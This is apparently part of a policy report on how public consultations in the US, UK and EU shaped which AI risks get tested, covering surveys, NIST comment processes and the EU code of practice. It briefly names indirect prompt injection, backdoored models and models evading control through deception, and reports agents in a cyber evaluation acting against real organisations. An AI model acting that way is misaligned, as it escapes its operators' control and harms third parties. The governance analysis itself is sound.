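Wording probably distorted the bottom of the ranking as well. One of the five lowest statements said that the model "does just repeat what the person using it will agree with". Whoever wrote it almost certainly meant "does not just repeat", because models telling users only what they want to hear is a recognised problem. If participants saw the sentence as printed, they were right to vote it down, and their votes don't measure how much they cared about that problem.

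### The removed statement and the roundtable

The organisers decided in advance to remove duplicates, nonsense, insults, irrelevant remarks and statements they "could not action on". Their example of the last kind was "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." They were gathering test ideas for an audience that included OpenAI, and testing AI would not satisfy that person's request.

However, the organisers kept a statement from the opposite extreme, a call to drop all regulation and "just let it run wild", which came last with a score of 20. They could therefore report that participants rejected unregulated AI, but they had no way of knowing how many would have preferred to give up AI altogether. This is a small-scale version of the problem Dahl described with his executive committee. The organisers could have let people vote on giving up AI and explained afterwards that the statement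 did not translate into a test. Legislators might have wanted to know the result, even though OpenAI would have had little use for it.

A ban might well have scored badly. The statement that AI is dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" scored only 35, the third-lowest score. But some people may have rejected it because it makes little sense after "I want to make sure".

Six participants later discussed their concerns with OpenAI. To choose them, the organisers contacted the first few people who had volunteered on a form and talked to them for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious and available. People who volunteer early and have time for a meeting are not a cross-section of the country, but these six could explain what a worry meant in practice, which participants could not do by voting between two sentences.

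One woman who used ChatGPT every day compared it to satellite navigation, which had left people unable to remember routes. She feared that AI would do the same to independent thinking, and said, "I see myself falling into that same trap." Another participant worried that governments would rely on AI's decisions so much that people would lose control over their own lives. The organisers used this discussion to define overreliance as taking less part in decisions, accepting a model's answers uncritically, and neglecting other sources of information.

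### OpenAI's reply

The organisers recommended that researchers develop tests for overreliance. They also wanted companies to monitor the effects of models after release, share data on how people use them, show that they enforce their usage rules, explain the technology better and create more opportunities for public input. The recommendation on monitoring had some direct support in the vote, where a statement that models should be assessed after release, "not just before they are released", came 33rd out of 136.

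OpenAI attended the discussion and wrote a reply, as it had agreed to, and also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. The organisers did not say whether those users' votes counted towards the ranking. In its reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed "more thorough evaluation" and said it had already discussed the risk in the GPT-4 system card, the document on risks that it published with that model. It said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but it did not name a test it would build, give a date, or say that any result would affect a release.

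The UK institute has since added overreliance to its research agenda, but as a subject for interviews and observation rather than a test that every new model must take. The institute gave no sign that the American vote had influenced it. It is unclear whether any AI company has built an overreliance test because of the exercise.

### Newer surveys

Later surveys used larger samples, and the best of them recruited people at random. They confirm that many people worry about relying on AI too much, but which risk ranks first depends heavily on how people can answer.

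In *How do people feel about AI?*, a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, people could choose any number of concerns about language models from a list. The most common, chosen by 66%, was that these models would weaken problem-solving and critical thinking. Biased content followed with 50% and harmful content with 47%. The top concern about AI that assesses cancer risk was a related one, overreliance on technology, with 64%.

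In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) let people explain in their own words why they rated the risks of AI as high. Of the 57% of Americans who gave that rating, 27% (about 15% of all adults) said their main reason was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships. When the same survey asked everyone how concerned they were that people would become worse at doing things on their own, 51% were extremely or very concerned. So a worry that few people raise unprompted may be one that half the country says it shares when a pollster suggests it. The unprompted answers are probably closer to what people would ask a testing body to do if nobody gave them a list.

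Concern about misuse varies even more. In Kennedy and colleagues' survey, only 11% of the Americans who saw high risks mentioned misuse in their own words. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. But respondents had only those two dangers to choose from, which left out job losses, false information and overreliance.

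| Country and date | Who answered | How they answered | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, June 2023 | 1,000 adults | Chose between pairs of statements | Statement: understanding AI and avoiding overreliance. Type of risk: misuse |
| UK, October–November 2024 | 3,513 adults | Picked concerns about language models from a list | Weaker problem-solving and critical thinking, 66% |
| US, June 2025 | The 57% of 5,023 adults who rated risks as high | Gave a main reason in their own words | Loss of human abilities and connections, 27% |
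| US, September 2026 | National sample of adults | Chose between two dangers | People using AI to do harm, 52% |

Concern about loss of control is also common. When Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised these figures. Roser interprets the combined 73% as the share who believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That goes a little too far, since someone can be somewhat concerned about a possibility they think very unlikely.

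Privacy was a much greater concern in later surveys than the 2023 ranking would suggest. The organisers had put it under "ethics and behaviour", which came eleventh. In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of 5,119 adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. In Britain, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, based on 2,055 adults in June 2026, found that data privacy, security and compliance was the most common reason people gave for limiting their use. A category's average score depends on everything in it, and privacy shared its category with toxic language and how human a chatbot seems.

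### What rules people want

Survey results are much more consistent on regulation than on which risk matters most. In Britain, 88% told the Ada Lovelace Institute that it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a harmful AI product. 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, though the two samples differed somewhat. *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll in which four in five UK adults wanted compulsory tests for AI-related harms before release. The Internet Watch Foundation, which campaigns against child sexual abuse material, commissioned that poll.

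Americans have similar views even when pollsters mention a downside. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) found that 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed progress. It also found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% chose the government and 37% the company itself.

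Answers about stopping development depend more on the options offered. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four views of what US companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe. These results are compatible, because people who want a slowdown may well support a pause when asked about it separately. A consultation that removes objections to building AI leaves out a view that many people partly share.

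Questions about speed give steadier results. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Gottfried and colleagues let people say they were unsure, and 16% did, but 63% still said AI was advancing too quickly.

People want rules but doubt that politicians can write them well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. This may be why independent experts are the most popular testers. In Britain, half of the people the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% felt they did.

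### From concerns to a list of tests

A government institute could not turn the top ten worries from one of these surveys directly into tests, because some of the strongest concerns are not about models. For example, no test of a model can show whether a country has sufficient regulation. The organisers of the 2023 exercise acknowledged that people's top concerns tended to go beyond what evaluations could cover, and they suggested reviewing company policies for oversight and governance.

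Even when a concern is about a model, someone has to decide what to measure. For overreliance, the organisers suggested comparing how often users accept false information from a language model and from a human. Suppose, with invented figures, that one chatbot gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and its users accept 8 of the wrong answers. A second chatbot gets only 2 wrong, but its users trust it so much that they accept both. The second misleads people a quarter as often, but its users accept 100% of its errors instead of 80%. Which chatbot does worse on overreliance depends on which of these numbers evaluators choose, and no survey has asked the public about that choice.

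Other harms develop too slowly to test for before release. The organisers wanted long-term studies of whether people lose skills when they use language models. Such a study could take years, and the company would have replaced the model several times by then. A testing body could still run one, but the results would be more useful to schools and employers than to anyone deciding whether to release the next model.

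People can also worry about a risk without wanting the government to test for it. In the AP-NORC poll, roughly eight in ten people said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. But someone who fears for their job may want retraining or a tax on automation rather than an evaluation. Vigers and Lall asked who should run tests before release, but their published findings do not cover which dangers to test for. They also did not ask which safety rules people wanted to keep. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* found that many people hold mixed or even inconsistent views. For example, more people worry about AI's effect on employment overall than about its effect on their own livelihoods.

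A more useful survey would describe several possible tests, give the cost of each and explain what officials would do with the results. Then it would ask people which tests to pay for. Most respondents would need time and information to answer well, and citizens' assemblies are designed to provide both.

National averages can also hide the concerns of a small group that bears most of a harm. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 39% of the British public were concerned about police use of facial recognition, the lowest share for any of several uses of AI, but 57% of Black respondents were. A testing institute that set its priorities by the national figure would put facial recognition near the bottom of its list, even though the people with the most reason to fear a false match were more worried about it.

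## The US institute: written comments on testing guidelines

The US institute has asked for written comments far more often than its British counterpart has. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, which routinely publishes drafts of its guidance for public comment. Since 2024 NIST has invited comments on the misuse of AI, the security of AI agents and the use of benchmarks. A draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks is open for comment until February 2027. In most of these notices, officials asked how to manage or measure risks they had already chosen.

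The institute has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. According to NIST's page of updates, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name it used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide it wrote with two federal security agencies. These agencies now use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI. The guide's definition of an "SI agent" closely matches NIST's definition of an "AI agent" from nine months earlier.

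The institute's work changed too. In 2024 it tested new models with the UK institute before their release. Since it was renamed in 2025, its updates have included several evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, and an agreement to help evaluate AI for federal agencies to buy. The updates include no request for public views on these priorities, though its updates page does not list everything NIST has published.

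### What a comment period obliges an agency to do

A US agency making a binding rule must normally follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes written comments. It must then consider the comments, respond to the significant ones and explain the final rule. If the agency ignores a serious objection, people affected by the rule can sue, and a court can strike the rule down.

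The Act exempts non-binding guidance. NIST's AI guidelines are voluntary, so a commenter whose objection NIST ignores has little hope of a remedy in court. NIST promised in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to consider every relevant comment that arrived on time, but it did not promise to answer any.

Guidance can still gain legal force later. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade body with nearly 400 members, warned NIST that legislators had begun to write the agency's guidance into law, for example in Colorado. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) make a similar argument in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. They expect courts to use NIST's standards to judge whether a company was negligent, and government buyers and insurers to demand compliance.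 A company might therefore have to follow guidance that NIST never had to defend against objections as it would a rule.

### The first draft on misuse

NIST AI 800-1 is a set of guidelines for companies on preventing misuse of their models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. A "dual-use foundation model" is a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

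President Biden had called for work on such guidelines in an October 2023 executive order. The order defined these models partly by their potential to help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to enable powerful cyberattacks, or to evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The institute's list of misuse risks followed this definition closely, covering weapons, cyberattacks, and deception and obfuscation, but it added sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

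So the White House had chosen most of the list before the public saw it. Commenters could still object to it, but the institute mainly asked them how to manage the risks. The institute also said the guidelines would not cover "other important risks" such as bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's tendency to make up facts), and referred readers to other federal guidance on those.

The draft asked companies to write "threat profiles", each describing a dangerous capability, who might exploit it, and what harmful task they might accomplish with it. The company would then estimate how much harm could follow and decide what level of risk was unacceptable, weighing the model's benefits against the danger. It would measure the risk and make sure it was under control before releasing the model.

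The company would make all of these judgments itself. The institute suggested asking outside experts to find gaps in the threat profiles. It also suggested that companies could share the profiles, and how they chose them, with the public or with selected parties.

### What commenters asked for

SIIA wanted the institute to focus on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If a criminal has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack with a search engine and a 12% chance with a new model, the marginal risk is 2 percentage points. This is a fair way to judge a single product, because withholding the model would not remove the other 10%.

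The comparison works less well for a series of products. If the baseline includes models already on the market, ten releases that each add only 2 percentage points would together raise the criminal's chance from 10% to 30%. Choosing the baseline is therefore partly a decision about who should be responsible for that total increase.

SIIA also wanted guidance for everyone who builds, sells or uses AI, not only the original developers, and separate treatment for open models, whose developers have less control over how people use them. It asked the institute to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance for it existed yet. It feared that publishing details of misuse risks could help attackers and expose companies to lawsuits.

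Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* as individual members of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford. They too wanted different treatment for open models and recommendations for other companies in the supply chain. But they asked more of the developers of the most capable models. They thought these developers should prepare a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

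They also objected to basing release decisions on numerical estimates of risk, and preferred to include thresholds for what a model can do. They suggested extending at least parts of the guidelines to biological design tools, which are specialised AI models that might not meet the order's definition. They also wanted developers to explain how outsiders, including the public, took part in assessing a model's risks.

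The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) raised a risk the draft had neglected, that misuse of one AI system can spread through a network of many working together. The center also wanted a way to report misuse after release. Neither SIIA nor Schuett and colleagues asked the institute to bring bias or discrimination back into the guidelines.

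### What changed in the second draft

The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credited feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. It described five main changes: more detail on how to test models, new appendices on particular risks, greater emphasis on marginal risk, better treatment of open models, and advice for the rest of the supply chain.

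The last three of these changes match requests from SIIA, but SIIA may not have caused them. Schuett and colleagues had also asked for two of them, and NIST did not say which comments led to which changes. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger AI safety rules, welcomed several changes "aligned with our earlier feedback" in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), including more detail on timelines.

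The list of risks changed as well, mostly by becoming narrower.

| Risk | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed, with a 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed, with a separate appendix |
| Deception and obfuscation | Listed | Not listed |
| Sexual images of children, and intimate images without consent | Listed, and suggested for threat profiles | Listed, but not among the examples for threat profiles |
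| Bias, discrimination and hallucination | Named as important but out of scope | Not named in the statement of scope |

NIST's announcement did not mention the removal of deception and obfuscation, and neither SIIA nor Schuett and colleagues had asked for it. The executive order had used the phrase to describe AI that evades human control, one of the UK institute's main categories. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) still quoted the order's definition in a footnote. The institute may have removed the item simply because guidelines on deliberate misuse by people are an odd place to cover a model that escapes control by itself. It also presented its list as examples.

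The government probably influenced the new appendices more than commenters did. In October 2024, President Biden had directed the institute to write guidance on testing, in a memorandum on AI and national security. The second draft added national security to its stated purpose. NIST described chemical, biological and cyber misuse as high-priority areas for public safety and national security.

The institute also dropped its advice that each company should identify a level of misuse risk it considers unacceptable. Under the new version, a company would choose safeguards suited to the capabilities it expected, taking account of its own tolerance for risk. Schuett and colleagues had recommended something close to this. The change also removed a step that would have made companies write down how much risk they were prepared to impose on other people.

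Some requests had less effect. The institute kept biological design tools outside the guidelines' scope, although it acknowledged in a footnote that people could misuse smaller, specialised models too. It did not add the "aspirational" labels SIIA had requested, but conceded in another footnote that current science might not allow a company to fully achieve every objective.

The second draft adds a section on the roles of eight groups besides developers, with "users and the public" listed last. Their role is to report misuse to the police, incident databases or companies, whereas academics can help develop ways of measuring misuse and outside auditors can help define standards. The institute was collecting public comments at the time, but it did not suggest that companies do the same when deciding which threats to test for.

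### An unfinished document

On 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft appeared, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. NIST continued to take comments until 15 March. Its *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) had said that NIST would publish all relevant comments and would not accept confidential submissions.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2025), which works on civil liberties, submitted comments, as did the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group in California (*Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, 2025). Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) wrote *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on behalf of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

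NIST has almost certainly never finished the guidelines. In January 2026 it still cited the second draft as the current version, and its updates page shows no final version up to November 2026. Second-round commenters therefore have no revised text to check for changes based on their comments. Even the experts whose advice NIST took in the first round have seen it adopted only in a draft, though an agency can also abandon a proposed binding rule.

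### The request on AI agents

In January 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, asked for information on the security of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with little human supervision. It had no draft for people to comment on, and its first question was which "unique security threats, risks, or vulnerabilities" affected these systems. NIST came closer here to asking the public which risks matter than in any other notice described in this section.

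But NIST had already limited the answers by asking about three kinds of risk. An attacker might feed an agent harmful data, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads (indirect prompt injection). Someone might have built a hidden weakness into the model. A model that nobody had tampered with might also threaten security by pursuing the wrong objective.

NIST said it was not seeking feedback on people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks. A nurse could therefore comment on the risk of criminals hijacking her hospital's AI agent, but the risk of criminals using their own agents to attack the hospital was out of scope. NIST pointed to AI 800-1 as its guidance on such misuse, but that document was still a draft, and its comment period had closed almost ten months earlier.

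The request was also hard for a non-specialist to answer. It was addressed particularly to agent developers, businesses that deploy agents and computer security researchers. NIST listed 24 questions and suggested nine for people with little time. Only two of the nine were about which threats exist and how they change, and the other seven were about controls, testing methods and monitoring. None was about whether some uses of agents were too dangerous to allow.

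According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and contribute to the institute's own evaluations. Commenters could therefore have an unusually direct influence, since a convincing comment could lead to a new test without any law or regulation.

### Who answered

Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 substantive comments and published a list of those they found noteworthy. The list includes 71 organisations or projects, not counting attachments and a second submission from one company. The totals by type are as follows.

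| Type of commenter | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 39 | 55% |
| Trade and industry bodies | 13 | 18% |
| University groups | 5 | 7% |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | 5 | 7% |
| Standards bodies | 3 | 4% |
| State agencies | 1 | 1% |
| Unclear | 5 | 7% |

Companies and their associations make up 52 of the 71, or 73%. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with banks, consultants and defence contractors. The only public authority is California's privacy regulator. No trade union, patients' group or consumer organisation appears.

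The list is a selection, so it may overstate the share of comments that came from businesses. Comments in the docket, the public file of submissions, are numbered up to at least 535, which suggests that several hundred more people or organisations commented. Many of them may have been private individuals. If so, almost none of their comments made the list of what specialists thought worth reading, and an official short of time might make a similar selection.

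The businesses agreed on many points. Most often, they said NIST should add sections on agents to its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Trade associations asked for voluntary, flexible guidance. Many commenters saw indirect prompt injection as the main threat, and several argued that a model's own refusals were not enough protection. They wanted at least one safeguard outside the model that would work the same way every time.

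Wallsten and Oh Lam think that no single company could capture the process, because the commenters came from many parts of the industry and no single firm dominated any part. This is more reassuring about competition between companies than about the public's interests. Rival firms can still share an interest in light rules, whereas a consumer group might have asked for compulsory ones.

One later document does resemble what some companies requested. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident did not fit cases in which an agent with legitimate access causes harm. In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's rules or controls. The comments may have influenced this definition, but so may real incidents that year, such as one discovered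 by the UK institute in which agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real organisations.

### Benchmarks, attacks and uplift

In the same month as the agent request, the institute published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators use to compare models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked which practices were useful, which were missing and which terms needed definitions. It did not ask which dangers benchmarks should cover, and the draft left each evaluator to define a test's objective.

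Comments on method can still affect what evaluators look for. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that benchmarks measure accuracy almost exclusively and neglect reliability. The researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly.

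For example, suppose that two agents each succeed 70% of the time on 100 tasks, so a benchmark that reports average accuracy gives them the same score. One always completes the same 70 tasks and fails the other 30, so its owner can keep it away from those 30. The other has a 70% chance of success on every task, every time. If both agents attempt every task five times, the predictable one will complete 70 tasks on all five attempts, while the unpredictable one will complete only about 17, because 0.7 to the fifth power is about 0.17.

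The Princeton researchers wanted evaluators to measure how consistent an agent is, how well it copes with changed conditions, whether it can predict its own failures, and how serious those failures are. They were answering a question about how to test, but if NIST accepted their advice, it would add a category of risk to many evaluations. An ordinary user who had lost money to an unpredictable agent could make the same complaint, but probably without test data like the researchers' 500 benchmark runs.

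NIST invited users of evaluation reports to comment, but the examples it gave were business decision-makers, procurement specialists and people who install AI systems. It asked for comments by email and did not plan to publish them, although it warned that they might be subject to public disclosure. Their influence is therefore harder to trace than that of comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 or the agent request. NIST's updates show no final version of AI 800-2.

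Two more drafts were open for comment at the start of December 2026. One, from NIST's cybersecurity programme, classifies attacks on AI systems, including attacks on agents, and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). Commenters could point out a threat missing from the list, but it is about attacks on AI and leaves out most of the harm AI might cause.

The other is NIST SP 2400-801, on "uplift", which is the extra help that AI gives people with a task. Evaluators usually measure it by comparing people who have access to a model with people who do not:

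uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

The 90-day comment period on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ends on 22 February 2027. Like AI 800-2, the draft describes how to carry out a kind of test and leaves the choice of tasks open.

Measuring uplift involves value judgments too. A model might raise novices' chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 0% to 5%, and experts' chance from 60% to 80%. The uplift is larger for experts, but there are many more novices. Which group to recruit for the test depends on whether evaluators worry more about many novices or a few skilled attackers.

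| Document | Comment period | Did NIST ask which risks to test for? |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, misuse | July to September 2024, and January to March 2025 | No. It asked for views on drafts that already had a list |
| Agent security request | January to March 2026 | Partly. It asked about threats within set limits |
| AI 800-2, benchmarks | January to March 2026 | No. It asked how to test |
| Classification of attacks | November to December 2026 | Partly. It asked for views on a draft list of attacks on AI |
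| SP 2400-801, uplift | November 2026 to February 2027 | No. It asked how to test |

### Whose comments change decisions

Research on other agencies suggests that who comments matters a great deal. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters asked for with the changes agencies made between the proposed and final rules. Businesses influenced the final rules, while other commenters had no comparable effect. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

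An earlier study, Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), covered fewer rules and found no undue business influence. McKay and Yackee's *Interest Group Competition on Federal Agency Rules* (2007) found that agencies tended to favour whichever side commented more. Businesses may therefore win partly because nobody comments against them, and a well-organised group of patients or workers could improve its chances by commenting.

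Sending thousands of identical letters is unlikely to be enough. Balla and colleagues (2020) found in *Lost in the flood?* that mass campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency were less likely than other comments to change a rule. Detailed evidence seems to count for more than the number of signatures. That is sensible for technical questions, but it disadvantages people whose objections are about values, such as how much risk a company may impose on others.

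These studies all cover binding rules, so they apply only loosely to NIST. No court can make the institute respond to comments, so it can ignore businesses as easily as anyone else. But voluntary guidelines achieve nothing unless companies choose to follow them, which gives officials a strong reason to keep companies happy. That reason probably matters more than the lack of court enforcement. The changes to AI 800-1 are consistent with this, but they involve only one document, and researchers and advocates had asked for some of the same things.

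Companies can also influence a draft before the public sees it. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had far more contact with officials before a proposal was published than public-interest groups did. By the time it publishes a proposal, an agency has usually decided what the rule will be about, and comments tend to change the details.

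The US institute works with companies much as the UK institute does, and such contact is equally hard to avoid. It has agreements with AI developers to test models before release, and it said the draft of AI 800-2 reflected its experience of "partnering with leading U.S. AI organizations". To give other people a comparable chance to influence its work, NIST could ask the public which risks to work on before its staff begin a draft, in language that someone outside the industry can answer.

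## The European Union: consultation on the list of systemic risks

The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States. In the summer of 2024, before anyone had written a draft, it asked outsiders which risks should be on its list, and it linked the list to a binding law, the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 people then took part in about nine months of drafting. The first two drafts included discrimination in the main list of risks, but the third did not, and civil society groups accused the drafters of abandoning fundamental rights.

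### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It requires companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the same as frontier models, to assess and reduce the systemic risks those models pose. A model qualifies if its developer used more than a set amount of computing power to train it, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it.

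Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the models. Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

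Elected politicians agreed this definition, but it is too general for a company to work out what to test for. The Act therefore provides for a more detailed code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign have to prove compliance in another way. The code's list is therefore the closest the EU has to an official list of dangers to test frontier models for.

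### Who took part

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, ran the first consultation from 30 July to 18 September 2024. It asked for views on the "systemic risk taxonomy", meaning the list of risks and how to classify them, and on copyright and transparency (Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT* reproduces the questionnaire, which invited "all stakeholders with relevant expertise and perspectives" and named academics, companies, civil society organisations, copyright holders and public authorities, but not ordinary citizens.

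The office received 427 submissions. CEPIC (2024), which represents picture agencies, reported that 32% (about 137) came from industry, 25% from copyright holders, 16% (about 68) from civil society and 13% from academia. The copyright holders probably wrote about their works rather than about risks such as biological weapons. Private individuals made up at most the remaining 14%, and probably less. In a separate consultation on the AI Act, about banned uses of AI and the definition of an AI system, citizens sent only 5.74% of nearly 400 replies, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator.

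Joining the drafting was harder. People had to apply by 25 August, less than four weeks after the call went out and during the summer holidays. Nearly 1,000 attended the first online plenary on 30 September, which the office closed to everyone else (European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). They then split into four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment (including the list of risks), technical safeguards, and how companies should govern themselves.

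Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code, not these participants. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests at stake. One was Yoshua Bengio, who had also advised the British Taskforce. Participants could speak at meetings and answer a survey on each draft, but they had no vote. They had less power than the residents on Philadelphia's policy committee, which was Arnstein's example of partnership.

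The drafters received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. The deadlines were short. Participants had from 19 December 2024 to 15 January 2025 to comment on the second draft, and 19 days to comment on the third. A large company can assign staff to read a long legal draft over Christmas more easily than a small charity can.

### Separate meetings for AI companies

The companies that provide general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that this was because they were the code's main addressees. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, before the drafters had published anything. By the end of March 2025, the timetable included a fourth round. Participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it, and the AI Office promised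 to send high-level minutes to everyone in the plenary.

Companies could make their case directly to the drafters before a first draft existed, as American companies often can with federal agencies. It makes sense to ask companies whether a testing requirement is workable, but civil society groups had to wait longer for a meeting of their own. The chairs planned extra workshops for them after the third draft (European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), and one took place on 24 March 2025, after discrimination had come off the main list.

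Participants disagreed about how fair the process was. The consumer group BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) praised the chairs' openness and thanked them for a civil society workshop. Euronews (2025) reported that two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages". In June 2025 the two groups planned to complain to the European Ombudswoman about alleged conflicts of interest in the drafting, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

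### How the list changed

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination (DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*). The survey on this draft had a separate section on the taxonomy (COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey*, 2024), so participants could object to the list itself.

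Some wanted a broader definition of discrimination. CDT (2024), the civil liberties group that also commented on the American misuse guidelines, wanted the drafters to remove "large-scale" because companies might otherwise neglect discrimination against small minorities. It also objected to "illegal" because nobody yet knew exactly how anti-discrimination law applied to these models.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, December 2024) kept both words and made automated AI research part of "loss of human oversight", which left five risks that every signatory would have to assess. Its examples of discrimination included models that help make important decisions about many people, and models that pass on discriminatory patterns to the many products other companies build on them. Signatories would also have to consider additional risks, including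 privacy, surveillance, sexual images of children, and intimate images of people who had not consented.

The drafters also published the practical criteria behind the list. A risk had to be recognised by major international frameworks, assessable by the company providing the model, and shown by earlier work to be at least partly measurable. Discrimination evidently met all three criteria. Like the UK institute's skills criterion, the measurability criterion favours risks that somebody has already studied.

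In March 2025, the drafters cut the main list to four risks. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) puts discrimination on a second list, of risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. The definition of manipulation also changed, with the examples going from election interference in the second draft to large-scale fraud and the manipulation of important decision-makers in the third.

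The final code, published in July 2025, has the same four compulsory risks.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
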